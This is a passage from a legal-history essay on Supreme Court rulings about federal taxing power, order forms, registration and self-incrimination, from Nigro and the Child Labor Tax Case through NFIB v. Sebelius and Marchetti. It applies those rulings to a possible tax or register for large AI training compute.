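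The challenge to the order forms came in *Nigro*. Frank Nigro and Roy Williams had sold an ounce of morphine to a man named Raithel without an order form. Williams was never caught, and Nigro received five years in the federal penitentiary at Leavenworth. The appeals court asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether the order-form rule applied only to people the Act required to register, and if not, whether it was constitutional. Nigro's lawyers cited both *Linder* and *Daugherty* and argued that Congress had been trying to regulate morals rather than raise revenue.

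Chief Justice William Howard Taft accepted their starting point. He wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had to treat the Act as a taxing measure, "for otherwise it would be no law at all". Every part of section 2 therefore had to help collect the taxes in section 1 or prevent people from evading them. He gave several reasons why it did:

- Narcotics are easy to hide and carry, and addicts will pay high prices and go to great lengths to get them, so a tax on them is unusually easy to evade.
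- A sale without a form is illegal on its face, so an officer who discovers one does not have to search the list of registered sellers.
- The forms carried buyers' names, so they created a register of lawful buyers as well as sellers.
- Some people could lawfully handle the drugs without registering, such as a druggist's employees. If they tried to sell, the need for a form would discourage both sides, because neither would want a record of the deal.

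Taft also addressed *United States v. Katz*, in which the Court had refused to read the Prohibition law as punishing a bootlegger for failing to keep records of his own illegal sales. He answered that the buyer supplies an order form before the sale to certify that the sale is lawful, whereas a record describes a sale already made.

On the constitutional question, Taft relied on *Doremus* and on the higher taxes of 1919. The Act now raised about $1 million a year and had brought in nearly $9 million since the amendment. The annual figure is somewhat higher than the $800,000 that the registrations and imports of 1926 imply, but of the same order of magnitude. Taft wrote that the change from a nominal charge to a substantial one had removed any doubt that the Act was really a tax.

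Three justices disagreed. McReynolds, joined by Sutherland, pointed out that Raithel could not have obtained a form because he was not a dealer. McReynolds argued that Congress could hardly have expected to collect more tax by requiring secret sellers to get forms their customers could not supply. He thought the real aim was to stop all sales except to registered people and patients with prescriptions. If that were allowed, he argued, Congress could tax tobacco, diamonds or silk and then let only a small class of people buy them. Butler, also joined by Sutherland, thought the Court did not need to rule on the Act's constitutionality, because section 1 already prohibited sales by unregistered people and section 2 should be read as governing registered ones.

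McReynolds was more persuasive about Nigro's own sale. Nigro had already broken the law by selling without registering, so the missing form gave the collector little additional information. Taft was more persuasive about the trade as a whole, which the forms made easier to trace. Bryant compares the ruling to banning all alcohol sales in order to make distributors pay the alcohol tax. That comparison goes too far, since the lawful medical trade continued and was paying about $1 million a year in tax. But Bryant is right that the order-form rule and the limits on who could register left ordinary users no lawful way to buy narcotics without a prescription.

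In *Nigro*, Taft mentioned *Linder* only in a quotation from *Daugherty*, so he never explained how the two rulings fit together. They are compatible if Congress may require a particular form for every sale, as *Nigro* held, but prosecutors may not use the same section to decide what an honest doctor can give a patient, as *Linder* held. *Nigro* is the more useful precedent for a government defending a compute register. It supports a rule that nobody may sell advanced chips without an official form from the buyer, as long as the tax is substantial and the forms help officials collect it. A developer could answer that chips for a large data center are far harder to hide than an ounce of morphine, so the tax needs less protection from evasion.

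### Enforcement after 1925

*Linder* changed what prosecutors had to show about a doctor, but it had less effect on who made the decisions. Good faith was now a matter of evidence, so a prosecutor who distrusted a doctor could allege bad faith and take the case to a jury. The doctor still risked five years in prison and could not know in advance what quantity a jury would consider moderate. The decision did not protect people outside medicine, such as Alston and Nigro. The registration system also continued as before, as the registrations of June 1926 show.

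Federal prosecutors seem to have kept much of their influence over addiction treatment after *Linder*. In 1970, Congress replaced the Harrison Act and told the federal health secretary to determine proper methods for treating addicts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress wanted to change the fact that criminal prosecutions "had turned on the opinions of federal prosecutors". Congress would have had less reason to step in if *Linder* had settled the matter in practice. But Kennedy's remark covers the whole period before 1970 and includes no count of cases, so it doesn't show how far Treasury agents changed their conduct in the years just after 1925, or whether doctors became more willing to treat addicts.

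### *Linder* in later cases

The Volokh Conspiracy traces later citations of *Linder*. The Court cited it in cases such as *United States v. Butler* (1936), which held that Congress had exceeded its taxing power. Brandeis also cited it in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), in his influential list of rules for avoiding constitutional questions. The Court continued to cite *Linder* after it became far more willing to uphold federal laws. In a 1942 case about butter, the justices cited it for the principle that Congress may use its powers to obtain social or health benefits only through provisions reasonably adapted to constitutional ends.

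By 1953 the Court seemed less comfortable with *Linder*. Upholding a gambling tax in *United States v. Kahriger*, the majority wrote that courts may not limit the taxing power unless a statute contains provisions "extraneous to any tax need", and it cited *Linder* as contrary authority. The Volokh Conspiracy calls this a misreading, and the criticism is persuasive. McReynolds had accepted the narcotics tax but objected to using the Act to control prescribing, which was extraneous to collecting the tax. *Linder* therefore fits within the exception the *Kahriger* majority described.

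The sentence about medical practice regained prominence in a dispute over assisted suicide. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which replaced the Harrison Act, rests on the commerce power, so the government no longer has to show that its drug rules help collect a tax. Oregon voters legalized assisted suicide for terminally ill patients in 1994. In November 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that prescribing federally controlled drugs for this purpose was not legitimate medicine. Doctors who did so could lose the federal registration needed to prescribe such drugs and could be prosecuted.

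In *Oregon v. Ashcroft* (2004), a divided Ninth Circuit panel struck down the rule. The majority quoted McReynolds on direct control of medical practice, but did not hold that Congress lacked the power to ban assisted suicide with controlled drugs. It reasoned that Ashcroft's rule approached the outer limits of federal power, so he needed unmistakably clear authority from Congress, which he did not have. *Linder* had used the Constitution in much the same way, as a reason to read a statute narrowly.

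The U.S. Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and attacked its reliance on *Linder*, calling the case a product of the *Lochner* era, the early twentieth-century period when the Court often struck down economic regulation. McReynolds had relied on *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, which the Court overruled in *United States v. Darby* (1941). The department also listed later decisions upholding federal drug laws, including a 1975 case in which the justices affirmed the conviction of a doctor who prescribed methadone in bulk. These objections are strong where Congress relies on the commerce power but have less force against a statute that rests on the taxing power alone, because *Darby* was a commerce case.

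The Supreme Court ruled for Oregon by six votes to three in *Gonzales*, but neither the majority nor the dissenters cited *Linder*. Kennedy decided the case on the wording and structure of the 1970 Act, and wrote that the Court need not even consider the clear-authority rule the Ninth Circuit had applied. He also said there was no question that the federal government can set uniform national standards for health and safety, which McReynolds's sentence, read literally, would not allow. Kennedy's reading of the Act was still close to *Linder*. He concluded that Congress had barred doctors from using prescriptions to deal in drugs and had otherwise left the general regulation of medicine to the states.

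Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, cited *Webb*, in which the Court refused to call an order for a habitual user's morphine a prescription, as proof that federal law had long set its own standard of legitimate medicine. He did not mention that the Court had narrowed that ruling six years later in *Linder*.

Kennedy's reasoning about registration bears more directly on AI than his reasoning about medicine. Until 1984 the attorney general had to register any doctor authorized by a state. Congress then let him refuse or cancel a registration in the public interest, after weighing five listed factors. Ashcroft's lawyers argued in effect that this power allowed him to decide which medical practices were lawful. Kennedy answered that Congress would not have described a limited power over individual registrations so carefully while also granting, by implication, the power to criminalize a whole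 class of conduct. Officials running a compute register would face the same objection if they used their power over individual registrations to outlaw a method of training.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered doctors' good faith again in *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned two doctors convicted under the 1970 Act. All nine justices voted to set aside the appeals courts' judgments. The majority held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without it. Justice Samuel Alito would have taken the rule from the Harrison Act cases. As the Federalist Society summarizes his opinion, a registered doctor who prescribes in good faith acts in the course of professional practice. According to SCOTUSblog, Alito would have made good faith a defense for the doctor to prove. Linder had been in a better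 position, because he won his appeal on the ground that prosecutors had never alleged bad faith.

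## The Child Labor Tax Case, 1922, and the health insurance mandate, 2012

The Harrison Act cases were mostly about the attached rules, because a tax of a dollar a year could hardly be called a punishment. A compute levy large enough to change what developers do would raise the question of whether the charge is a tax at all. The Supreme Court gave its two fullest answers in 1922, when it held that a charge Congress had called a tax was really a penalty, and in 2012, when it held that the charge before it was a tax even though Congress had called it a penalty.

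### A tenth of a year's profits for one boy

In *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's ban on shipping goods made with child labor. Congress tried again in February 1919 with a tax. It had reason to expect success because the Court had consistently upheld taxes with social aims, as the encyclopedia article *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co. (Child Labor Tax Case)* points out.

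According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922), the tax applied to mines and quarries that employed children under sixteen, and to factories, mills, canneries and workshops that employed children under fourteen. A factory also owed it if it let children of fourteen or fifteen work more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or between seven in the evening and six in the morning. A business that did any of these things owed 10% of its entire net profits for the year.

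The Drexel Furniture Company of western North Carolina let one boy under fourteen work in its factory in 1919. In September 1921 the local tax collector, Bailey, assessed the company $6,312.79, which implies net profits of about $63,000. Drexel paid under protest, sued for a refund and won. The Supreme Court affirmed eight to one, with Justice Clarke dissenting.

Chief Justice Taft asked whether Congress had imposed a tax that restrained employers only incidentally, as any tax does, or had used a so-called tax to regulate them. He noted that Congress had written a detailed code on ages and hours, and that only employers who broke it owed anything. The amount did not depend on how badly they broke it, so a factory paid a tenth of its profits whether it employed one child for a day or five hundred all year. An employer who honestly mistook a child's age owed nothing, and Taft observed that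 "Scienter" (knowing wrongdoing) "is associated with penalties, not with taxes." The factories were also open to inspection by officials from the Department of Labor, whose normal job was to protect workers.

The margarine tax had grown with every pound sold, but the child labor tax did not grow with the number of children employed. Drexel owed $6,312.79 for its first underage worker and would have owed nothing more for a second. This structure makes little sense as a tax on the use of child labor, but it is an effective threat to an employer who has not yet hired a child. Taft perhaps made too much of the inspectors. They could enter only when the tax commissioner asked, and they presumably knew more than revenue officers about checking children's ages.

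Taft conceded that Congress may tax something partly to discourage it. But he wrote that "there comes a time" when a so-called tax has so many penalizing features that it becomes a mere penalty. Otherwise, he reasoned, Congress could take over any subject left to the states by writing a complete set of rules for it and taxing every violation.

He added that the difference between a tax and a penalty may be immaterial where a government has the power to impose both. This qualification matters more now than it did in 1922, when the Court thought Congress had no power over child labor in factories. The Court overruled *Hammer* in 1941, so Congress could now ban the practice directly. The distinction remains crucial for a law that rests on the taxing power alone.

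### How Taft distinguished *Doremus*

The government cited four earlier cases, including *Veazie Bank*, *McCray* and *Doremus*. Taft answered that the taxpayers in *Veazie Bank* (bank notes) and *McCray* (margarine) had objected only to the rate. In both cases, he wrote, Congress had increased an admittedly lawful tax, and neither act contained a detailed code of conduct like the one in the child labor law.

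*Doremus* was harder to set aside because the Harrison Act did regulate conduct in detail. Taft distinguished it by the purpose of the rules. Every narcotics dealer owed the special tax, whether or not he used the order forms correctly, and the Court had found that the forms helped officials collect it. The child labor tax fell only on employers who broke the rules. Those who obeyed owed nothing, so the rules could not help officials collect a tax from them.

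Taft also tightened Day's test when he described *Doremus*. He wrote that the rules must be "naturally and reasonably adapted" to collecting the tax. McReynolds repeated that wording in *Linder*, citing the child labor case.

His distinction from *McCray* is weaker. A margarine maker could avoid nearly all of the ten-cent tax by leaving out the yellow dye, so that tax also fell on people who didn't do what Congress preferred. The best reply is that every pound of margarine, dyed or not, was taxed, and that the amount owed rose with sales.

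A compute statute could follow either pattern. If it taxes every developer per operation and requires logs of those operations, the logs serve the same purpose as the narcotics order forms. If it taxes only developers who skip a safety test, it resembles the child labor tax.

### Grain futures and illegal liquor

On the same day, Taft applied the child labor ruling to the Future Trading Act of 1921 in *Hill v. Wallace* (1922). The Act taxed contracts for the future delivery of grain at 20 cents a bushel. It exempted farmers and other sellers who already owned the grain, and trades made through an exchange that the Secretary of Agriculture had approved. To get approval, an exchange had to prevent price manipulation, keep its members from spreading false crop reports and admit farmers' cooperatives.

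The tax was 15% to 50% of the value of the grain, while the ordinary tax on such contracts was two cents per $100. Taft concluded that Congress was trying to force the exchanges to follow its rules, many of which had nothing to do with collecting the tax. The tax and the rules could not be separated, so both were invalid. He suggested, without deciding, that the Act's separate tax on grain options would be valid by itself. In *Trusler v. Crooks* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that tax too, as part of the same plan to regulate the exchanges.

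An AI statute could easily repeat the design Congress used for the grain exchanges by waiving a compute levy for developers with an approved safety plan. Charging developers without approval ten times the standard rate would carry a similar risk, although all developers would at least owe the tax.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a surcharge of that kind in *United States v. Constantine* (1935). Constantine sold malt liquor at his restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, in violation of state and city law. He had paid the ordinary $25 federal tax on retail liquor dealers, but not a further $1,000 "special excise tax" that Congress had imposed since 1919 on dealers who broke state or local law.

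Justice Owen Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Constantine owed the $25 even though his business was illegal, but that the $1,000 was a penalty. It was forty times the ordinary tax, and it applied only because he had committed a crime. Congress could have punished him while national Prohibition lasted, but the repeal of the Eighteenth Amendment had ended that power. The Treasury had classed the charge as a penalty in 1926, but after repeal it told collectors to treat the charge as a special tax and prepared stamps for it.

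Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented, joined by Brandeis and Stone. He accused the majority of psychoanalyzing legislators and thought Congress might simply have been taxing a secretive business that made larger profits and cost more to police. Larger profits and policing costs could justify some surcharge, but every retailer owed the same $1,000 regardless of earnings, and Cardozo did not estimate either amount.

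The size of the surcharge alone cannot have settled the case. In *McCray*, the Court had upheld a ten-cent tax on colored margarine that was also forty times the quarter-cent rate on uncolored margarine. McCray owed the higher rate because of the product he sold, while Constantine owed the surcharge because he had broken the law.

### The health insurance payment

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance. From 2014, people who did not comply had to make a payment to the Internal Revenue Service along with their income tax. Congress called this payment a penalty. For 2016, according to Open Casebook's *NFIB v. Sebelius (2012)*, it was 2.5% of household income, but at least $695 and at most the average price of a basic insurance policy.

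Chief Justice John Roberts thought the law read most naturally as a command to buy insurance. He and the four dissenters agreed that the commerce power did not authorize such a command, because people without insurance were not engaged in commerce that Congress could regulate. He therefore asked whether a court could fairly read the law as a tax on going without insurance. Roberts used constitutional avoidance to save the statute, whereas McReynolds had used it in *Linder* to narrow one. Four other justices joined Roberts's conclusion that the payment was a valid tax.

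Roberts compared the payment with the child labor tax in the opinion, which is reprinted in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Individual Mandate as a Tax* (2012). Someone earning $35,000 would owe about $60 for each month without insurance, and someone earning $100,000 about $200, when a policy cost about $400 a month, so many people could reasonably choose to pay. They owed the money whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule. Only the IRS collected it, and Congress had barred the agency from prosecuting anyone or seizing property to collect it. Roberts also expected the payment to raise considerable revenue, which supported treating it as a tax until Congress later cut the amount to zero.

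Roberts wrote that a penalty is punishment for an unlawful act. People without insurance faced no legal consequence beyond the payment, and the government's lawyers agreed that anyone who paid had fully complied with the law. Forecasters expected four million people a year to pay, and Roberts doubted that Congress had meant to create "four million outlaws".

| Feature | Child labor tax, 1919 | Health insurance payment, 2016 |
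|---|---|---|
| Name in the statute | Excise tax | Penalty |
| Who owed it | Employers who broke rules on children's ages and hours | People without health insurance |
| Amount | 10% of a year's net profits | 2.5% of income, at least $695, at most the average premium |
| Did it grow with the conduct? | No, one child for a day cost as much as 500 for a year | Yes, it rose with each month uninsured |
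| Did knowledge matter? | Yes, an honest mistake about age was a defense | No |
| Who enforced it | Treasury, with Labor Department inspectors | IRS only, without prosecutions |
| The Court's ruling | Penalty | Tax |

Roberts warned in a footnote that a charge is not automatically a tax just because the IRS collects it and liability does not depend on the payer's knowledge. Otherwise, Congress could expand its power to impose criminal fines by having the IRS enforce them instead of the FBI.

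The name Congress chose did affect when the lawsuit could be brought. The Anti-Injunction Act bars suits to stop the collection of a tax, so a taxpayer normally has to pay first and then sue for a refund, as Drexel did. The Court could hear the health insurance case early because Congress had called the payment a "penalty". If Congress called a compute levy a tax, developers would probably have to pay before they could challenge it. In *Hill*, the Court made an exception for grain traders, who would otherwise have had to risk prosecution or sue for refunds on a great many daily trades.

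Roberts also held that the payment was not a direct tax. He noted that the Court had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct even after the Sixteenth Amendment, which allowed an unapportioned income tax. This observation strengthens the objection to an annual charge for owning AI chips.

### Less control than regulation

Roberts wrote that the taxing power is broader than the commerce power but gives Congress less control over what people do. Under the commerce power, Congress can order people to act and imprison those who refuse, but under the taxing power it can make them pay money into the Treasury, "no more", so anyone willing to pay can still lawfully choose whether to act. That was his answer to the possible objection that the Court had denied Congress one power and given it the same thing under another name.

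An AI developer who paid the levy could therefore go ahead with a training run that officials considered dangerous. Congress could make the run expensive but would need some other power to forbid it.

Taken literally, Roberts's statement conflicts with the Harrison Act cases. Selling narcotics without an order form could mean five years in prison even if buyer and seller had both paid the tax, and the Court upheld that rule in *Doremus* and *Nigro*. Roberts was considering a payment with no such rules attached. The cases are consistent if Congress may punish people for breaking rules that help it collect a tax, but may not use the taxing power to punish the taxed activity itself.

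### The dissent

Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito dissented jointly. In the part of their opinion that National Review (2012) published, they wrote that the government was defending a kind of charge never before seen in the Court's reports, one that was both a penalty and a tax for constitutional purposes. They thought it had to be one or the other. They objected to treating this charge as a tax, not to Congress's power to tax the uninsured. Congress had written that people "shall" have insurance and must otherwise pay a "penalty", and the dissenters accused Roberts of imposing a tax through judicial legislation.

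Roberts replied with an example. Suppose Congress made everyone whose house lacked energy-efficient windows pay $50, adjusted for income, with their tax return. Roberts said everybody would recognize this as a tax, and that calling it a "penalty" should not change that.

The dissenters' reading was closer to what Congress wrote, as Roberts more or less admitted. But Taft had refused to let Congress turn a penalty into a tax by renaming it, and it would be odd if calling a tax a penalty could stop it from being a tax. Still, there is a reason to hold Congress to its words. In *Veazie Bank*, Chase had left it to voters to correct oppressive taxes, which may be harder when their representatives deny having passed a tax. Anyone drafting a compute levy can easily avoid this dispute by calling it a tax and not ordering anyone to refrain from training.

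### How high the rate can go

Roberts declined to say at what point a charge becomes too punitive to be a tax, because the health payment would have passed even the strict test of 1922. The law firm Sidley wrote in a commentary that the opinions raised far more questions than they answered about when an act of Congress becomes too coercive.

The percentages in these cases do not establish a limit on the taxing power. The grain tax the Court struck down was 15% to 50% of the grain's value. By Roberts's figures, the health payment it upheld was 15% of the price of a policy for someone earning $35,000 and 50% for someone earning $100,000. But the economic effects were very different. The Chicago traders said none of them could afford to trade futures if they had to pay the tax, while an uninsured person at either income still saved at least half the premium by making the payment instead of buying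 insurance.

Roberts's comparison with the price of insurance is also hard to apply to AI. People could avoid the health payment by buying insurance at a known price, but a developer avoids a training tax by not training, or by training a smaller model, and neither has a price. A court might instead compare the tax with the cost of the run or the developer's expected profit. Suppose a run costs $500 million and the developer expects to earn $1 billion from the model. A $50 million tax would leave the run well worth doing, but a $600 million tax would stop it. Under *McCray*, even the larger tax might be valid if it fell on all large runs at the same rate per operation and Congress attached no code of conduct. A challenger would cite Roberts, who thought it important that people had a real choice to pay.

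An exemption would make the comparison easier, and probably worse for the government. If Congress waived the $50 million tax for any developer that passed a $5 million safety test, a court could treat the test as the equivalent of the insurance policy. The health payment could never exceed the price of insurance, but this tax would be ten times the price of the test. The tax would look like the grain tax in *Hill*, even if it were small compared with the cost of the training run.

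The Court has also not explained how to weigh the features when some suggest a tax and others a penalty, as they probably would for a compute levy. The IRS would collect the money but might need engineers from another agency to check developers' logs. Given Taft's objection to the labor inspectors, those engineers should probably work for the Treasury, or at least do nothing except measure compute. Congress might also want to be lenient with developers who misjudge their compute in good faith, but forgiving the tax itself would add a knowledge requirement like the one in the child labor law. Forgiving only the fine for late payment would be safer. A flat charge on every run above 10²⁶ FLOP would be the same for a run just over the threshold as for one a hundred times larger. Taxing each operation above the threshold would avoid this problem.

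## Marijuana and gambling taxes, and the right against self-incrimination

In the child labor and liquor cases, the Supreme Court refused to let Congress punish people through a tax. But it upheld the marijuana tax of 1937 and the gambling tax of 1951, both modeled on the Harrison Act, as valid uses of the taxing power. Most people who owed these taxes were breaking state law, so registering could incriminate them. In the late 1960s the Court held that the government could not punish such people for failing to register, because the Fifth Amendment bars it from forcing anyone to give evidence against himself in a criminal case.

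### A hundred dollars an ounce

Under the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937, importers, growers, dealers and doctors had to register and pay a special tax of $1 to $24 a year. With few exceptions, nobody could transfer marijuana without an official order form obtained by the buyer. These requirements resembled the Harrison Act's, but Congress added a tax on each transfer, which the buyer paid when applying for the form. Registered buyers paid $1 an ounce and unregistered buyers $100. If a sale went ahead without the form or payment of the tax, the seller owed the tax too.

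In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the government sued a group of sellers for $8,701.65 in tax and interest, which corresponds to at most 87 ounces at the higher rate. A district court had agreed with the sellers that the charge was a penalty. As in *Doremus*, nobody appeared for the defendants in the Supreme Court, and the government won.

Justice Tom Clark conceded that Congress wanted to confine marijuana to industry and medicine, and that the charge closely resembled a penalty. But he held that a tax remains valid even if it "definitely deters" the taxed activity, raises negligible revenue or affects matters that Congress could not otherwise regulate. He relied partly on *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), which had upheld a federal firearms tax.

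Clark also defended the hundredfold difference between the rates. He reasoned that unregistered buyers were unlikely to apply for a form or pay the tax, and that dealers would readily supply them unless the dealers risked owing it themselves. The money would also help pay for detecting secret sales. Cardozo had made a similar point about policing costs in his *Constantine* dissent.

Clark was less convincing when he said that the tax did not depend on a crime. The Act allowed a sale to an unregistered buyer who obtained a form, but the seller became liable only if the sale took place without one, which was illegal. Clark did not mention *Constantine*. The best way to distinguish that case is that a marijuana buyer could owe the $100 without breaking any federal rule, while only dealers who broke the law owed the liquor surcharge.

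Congress could use the same arrangement for AI chips. It could tax sales to unregistered buyers at a much higher rate and make the supplier liable for the tax if the buyer did not pay. *Sanchez* would support that rate as protection for the ordinary tax, as long as an unregistered buyer could still pay and complete the purchase.

### The gambling tax

The Revenue Act of 1951 taxed bookmakers and lottery operators at 10% of the bets they accepted, plus a special tax of $50 a year. It also required them to register their names, addresses and places of business, and to list everyone who took bets for them. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed charges against Kahriger, who had neither registered nor paid. The judge thought the registration questions were meant to aid law enforcement and so invaded the states' police power. Seven other district courts had disagreed.

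In *United States v. Kahriger* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that names and addresses are routine in tax returns and make the tax easier to collect. He distinguished *Constantine* on the ground that gamblers owed this tax whether or not they were breaking state law. That was formally true, but Congress had exempted state-licensed racetrack betting and most informal games. Justice William Brennan later pointed out in *Grosso v. United States* (1968) that these exemptions left a tax almost exclusively on illegal, organized gambling.

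Kahriger also argued that the tax had failed as a revenue measure because it had brought in about $4.4 million, when supporters had expected $400 million a year. Reed answered that the Court had upheld the narcotics and marijuana taxes, which had raised only $914,910, and the firearms taxes, which had raised only $28,911.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented on police-power grounds, and Justice William O. Douglas agreed with him on that point. Frankfurter accepted that Congress may use a tax to influence something it could regulate directly, but he thought it could not directly regulate gambling within a state. He cited the scandals over gambling and corrupt politics that had led to the law, the failures of local police, and the debates in Congress, where one member had hoped the tax would eliminate this kind of gambling. Frankfurter insisted that he was judging only a purpose visible in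 the statute, not motives as such. But much of his evidence came from outside the statute, and the Court in *McCray* had told judges to ignore such evidence.

His better evidence was the registration rule, which he thought Congress had designed to extract confessions for state prosecutors. Justice Robert Jackson, who shared some of this concern, called the law "a plan to tax out of existence the professional gambler". He joined the majority only because he feared that a broad ruling against the law would damage legitimate taxes.

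In a separate dissent that Douglas joined, Justice Hugo Black relied on the Fifth Amendment. He argued that a gambler faced federal prison if he did not register and state prison if he did. Reed replied that the privilege against self-incrimination covers only past acts, while registration was a condition for future gambling. In *Lewis v. United States* (1955), the Court added that anyone who wanted to avoid the choice could stop gambling.

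### When registration became a confession

The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned both answers on January 29, 1968, in *Marchetti v. United States*. Prosecutors said James Marchetti had been taking bets in Connecticut, and a jury had convicted him of failing to register, failing to pay the $50 tax and conspiring to evade it. Justice John Marshall Harlan considered what would have happened if Marchetti had obeyed the law.

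He would have had to file a form stating whether he was in the business of accepting bets and naming his agents and employees. He could not pay anonymously, because the tax office refused the $50 without the form. After paying, he would have had to display a tax stamp at his place of business or carry it with him. The tax office also kept a public list of everyone who had paid and had to give a certified copy to any state or local prosecutor who asked.

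Every state except Nevada broadly prohibited gambling, and prosecutors had often used the stamps as evidence at trial. In Georgia, buying a stamp was prima facie evidence of professional gambling, enough to support a finding of guilt unless the defendant rebutted it. Chattanooga, Tennessee, had made possessing a stamp an offense.

Harlan concluded that registration created a "real and appreciable" danger of self-incrimination. He rejected Reed's distinction between past and future acts. Someone who declares that he is about to take bets draws attention to bets he has already taken, and may also be admitting to a conspiracy. Harlan also rejected the argument that gamblers could just stop gambling. The privilege protects guilty people too, he wrote, and it would offer little protection if they lost it by choosing to break the law.

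The privilege was therefore a complete defense to all the charges against Marchetti. The Court overruled *Kahriger* and *Lewis* only on self-incrimination, so *Kahriger* is still a precedent on the taxing power. In *Grosso*, decided the same day, the Court applied the new rule to the 10% tax on bets, which required a monthly return. Harlan wrote in a footnote that the privilege prevented a conviction for nonpayment but did not cancel the tax.

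The government had suggested a compromise in which gamblers would still register but prosecutors could not use the information. Harlan found this attractive in principle but declined to impose it. Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the lists, and the compromise would have required them to prove in each gambling case that none of their evidence came from the tax office. He thought Congress should decide whether the revenue was worth that burden.

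Chief Justice Earl Warren, the only dissenter, would have removed only the rule that sent names to prosecutors. He pointed out that the gambling taxes had raised $115 million in recent years, and he feared the ruling would endanger other federal registers, including those of distillers, vinegar makers and firearms dealers. Harlan's reasoning was narrower than Warren suggested, because it depended on the register being aimed at a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". A vinegar maker admits no crime by registering, and for the same reason most doctors and druggists could register safely under the Harrison Act, even though it too opened their order forms to state officials.

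### Firearms and marijuana

The third decision of that day, *Haynes v. United States* (1968), concerned the National Firearms Act of 1934, which taxed machine guns, silencers, short-barreled shotguns and similar weapons. Owners did not have to register a weapon if they had acquired it in compliance with the Act's other rules. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had broken those rules, and registering would have exposed them to prosecution. The Court held that the right against self-incrimination gave Haynes a full defense. *National Firearms Act*, a history of the law by the federal firearms bureau (ATF), describes the Act as "virtually unenforceable" after this ruling.

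The next case involved the marijuana tax and Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist who promoted psychedelic drugs. In December 1965, Leary drove from New York to the Mexican border with his two teenage children and two other people. Mexican officials apparently turned them back, and a US customs officer at Laredo, Texas, then found small amounts of marijuana in the car and on his daughter. A jury convicted Leary on charges that included transporting marijuana without having paid the transfer tax.

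In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Leary's conviction. To pay the marijuana tax, Leary would have needed an order form recording his name, the seller's name and the quantity. The tax office would have kept a copy for state drug officers to inspect. Possession was a crime in all fifty states. There were exceptions for people such as researchers, doctors and their patients, but nearly all of them either had registered or did not need the form. An unregistered buyer who applied for the form was therefore identifying himself as a probable criminal.

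The government answered that in practice officials would never have given Leary a form. Under the regulations, they registered only people who could lawfully handle marijuana under state law, and issued forms only to registrants. The government argued that he therefore had no reason to apply and would not have had to incriminate himself. Harlan rejected this because Congress had intended unregistered people to be able to pay the $100 tax. The government's argument would also have weakened *Sanchez*, since a tax that officials refuse to accept is hard to distinguish from a ban.

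The defense did not extend to everyone in the illegal trade. In *Minor v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two men who claimed the same privilege after selling heroin and marijuana without order forms. The buyer had to obtain the form, and the justices thought illegal buyers so unlikely to do so that the sellers faced no real risk of incriminating themselves. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 replaced the marijuana tax.

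### How Congress repaired the firearms register

Later in 1968, Congress kept the firearms tax but rewrote the registration rules. It no longer required people to register weapons they already held illegally, and gave them no way to do so. Makers and importers registered new weapons instead. An owner who wanted to transfer a weapon had to apply first, sending the recipient's fingerprints and photograph, along with a law enforcement official's certificate that the weapon was for lawful use.

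Congress also adopted a version of the restriction that Harlan had declined to impose. The government could not use anything in an application or registration, directly or indirectly, as evidence against the person who filed it in a prosecution for an offense committed before or at the time of filing.

Defendants charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades argued that the new restriction did not protect them enough. Possessing grenades was a crime in California, they said, so federal registration could still incriminate them there. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Justice Douglas, who had dissented in *Kahriger*, wrote that the remaining risk was trifling, given the restriction and the government's assurance that in practice the tax office did not share its records with other agencies. He added that the Fifth Amendment does not protect people from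 the consequences of crimes they have yet to commit.

An assurance about current practice is a weak safeguard, because officials can change the practice. Brennan's concurring opinion gave a better reason. He read the statute itself as barring California from using the federal filing, even to prosecute possession after the filing date, because continued possession was the same ongoing offense. If a compute register might expose individuals to prosecution, its statute should likewise limit how the filings can be used.

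### Companies and their employees

Marchetti, Grosso, Haynes and Leary were all individuals, but the companies that train large AI models are almost always corporations. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. The justices reasoned that a state creates a corporation and gives it special powers, so the government may inquire into how the corporation uses them.

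Later decisions, known as the collective-entity cases, extended the rule to the people who hold a company's records. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), a company president had to hand over corporate letter books even though they might incriminate him. *Bellis v. United States* (1974) applied the rule to a former partner in a three-partner law firm. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a five-to-four majority applied it to a man who was the sole shareholder of his companies. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell a jury that he had produced them.

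An AI company therefore could not refuse to register or to produce its training logs, even if doing so showed that it had broken another law. This would hold even if most states banned large training runs and the register became, in effect, a list of offenders. *Marchetti* would protect an individual bookmaker in that position, but not an incorporated AI developer.

Employees have more protection when officials seek testimony rather than documents. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that a union official could refuse to testify about the whereabouts of missing union records. An engineer could similarly refuse to explain a gap in a training log if the explanation might incriminate her. But the company could not use her refusal as an excuse not to answer. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court said that a corporation must appoint someone who can answer for it without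 incriminating themselves.

Individuals who train models in their own names could claim the privilege, because the collective-entity rule does not cover sole proprietorships. Few could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though a tax on chips or a much lower threshold might apply to some. Even these individuals would probably have to keep and produce logs under the required-records doctrine of *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), in which a fruit wholesaler had to hand over sales records that wartime price rules required him to keep.

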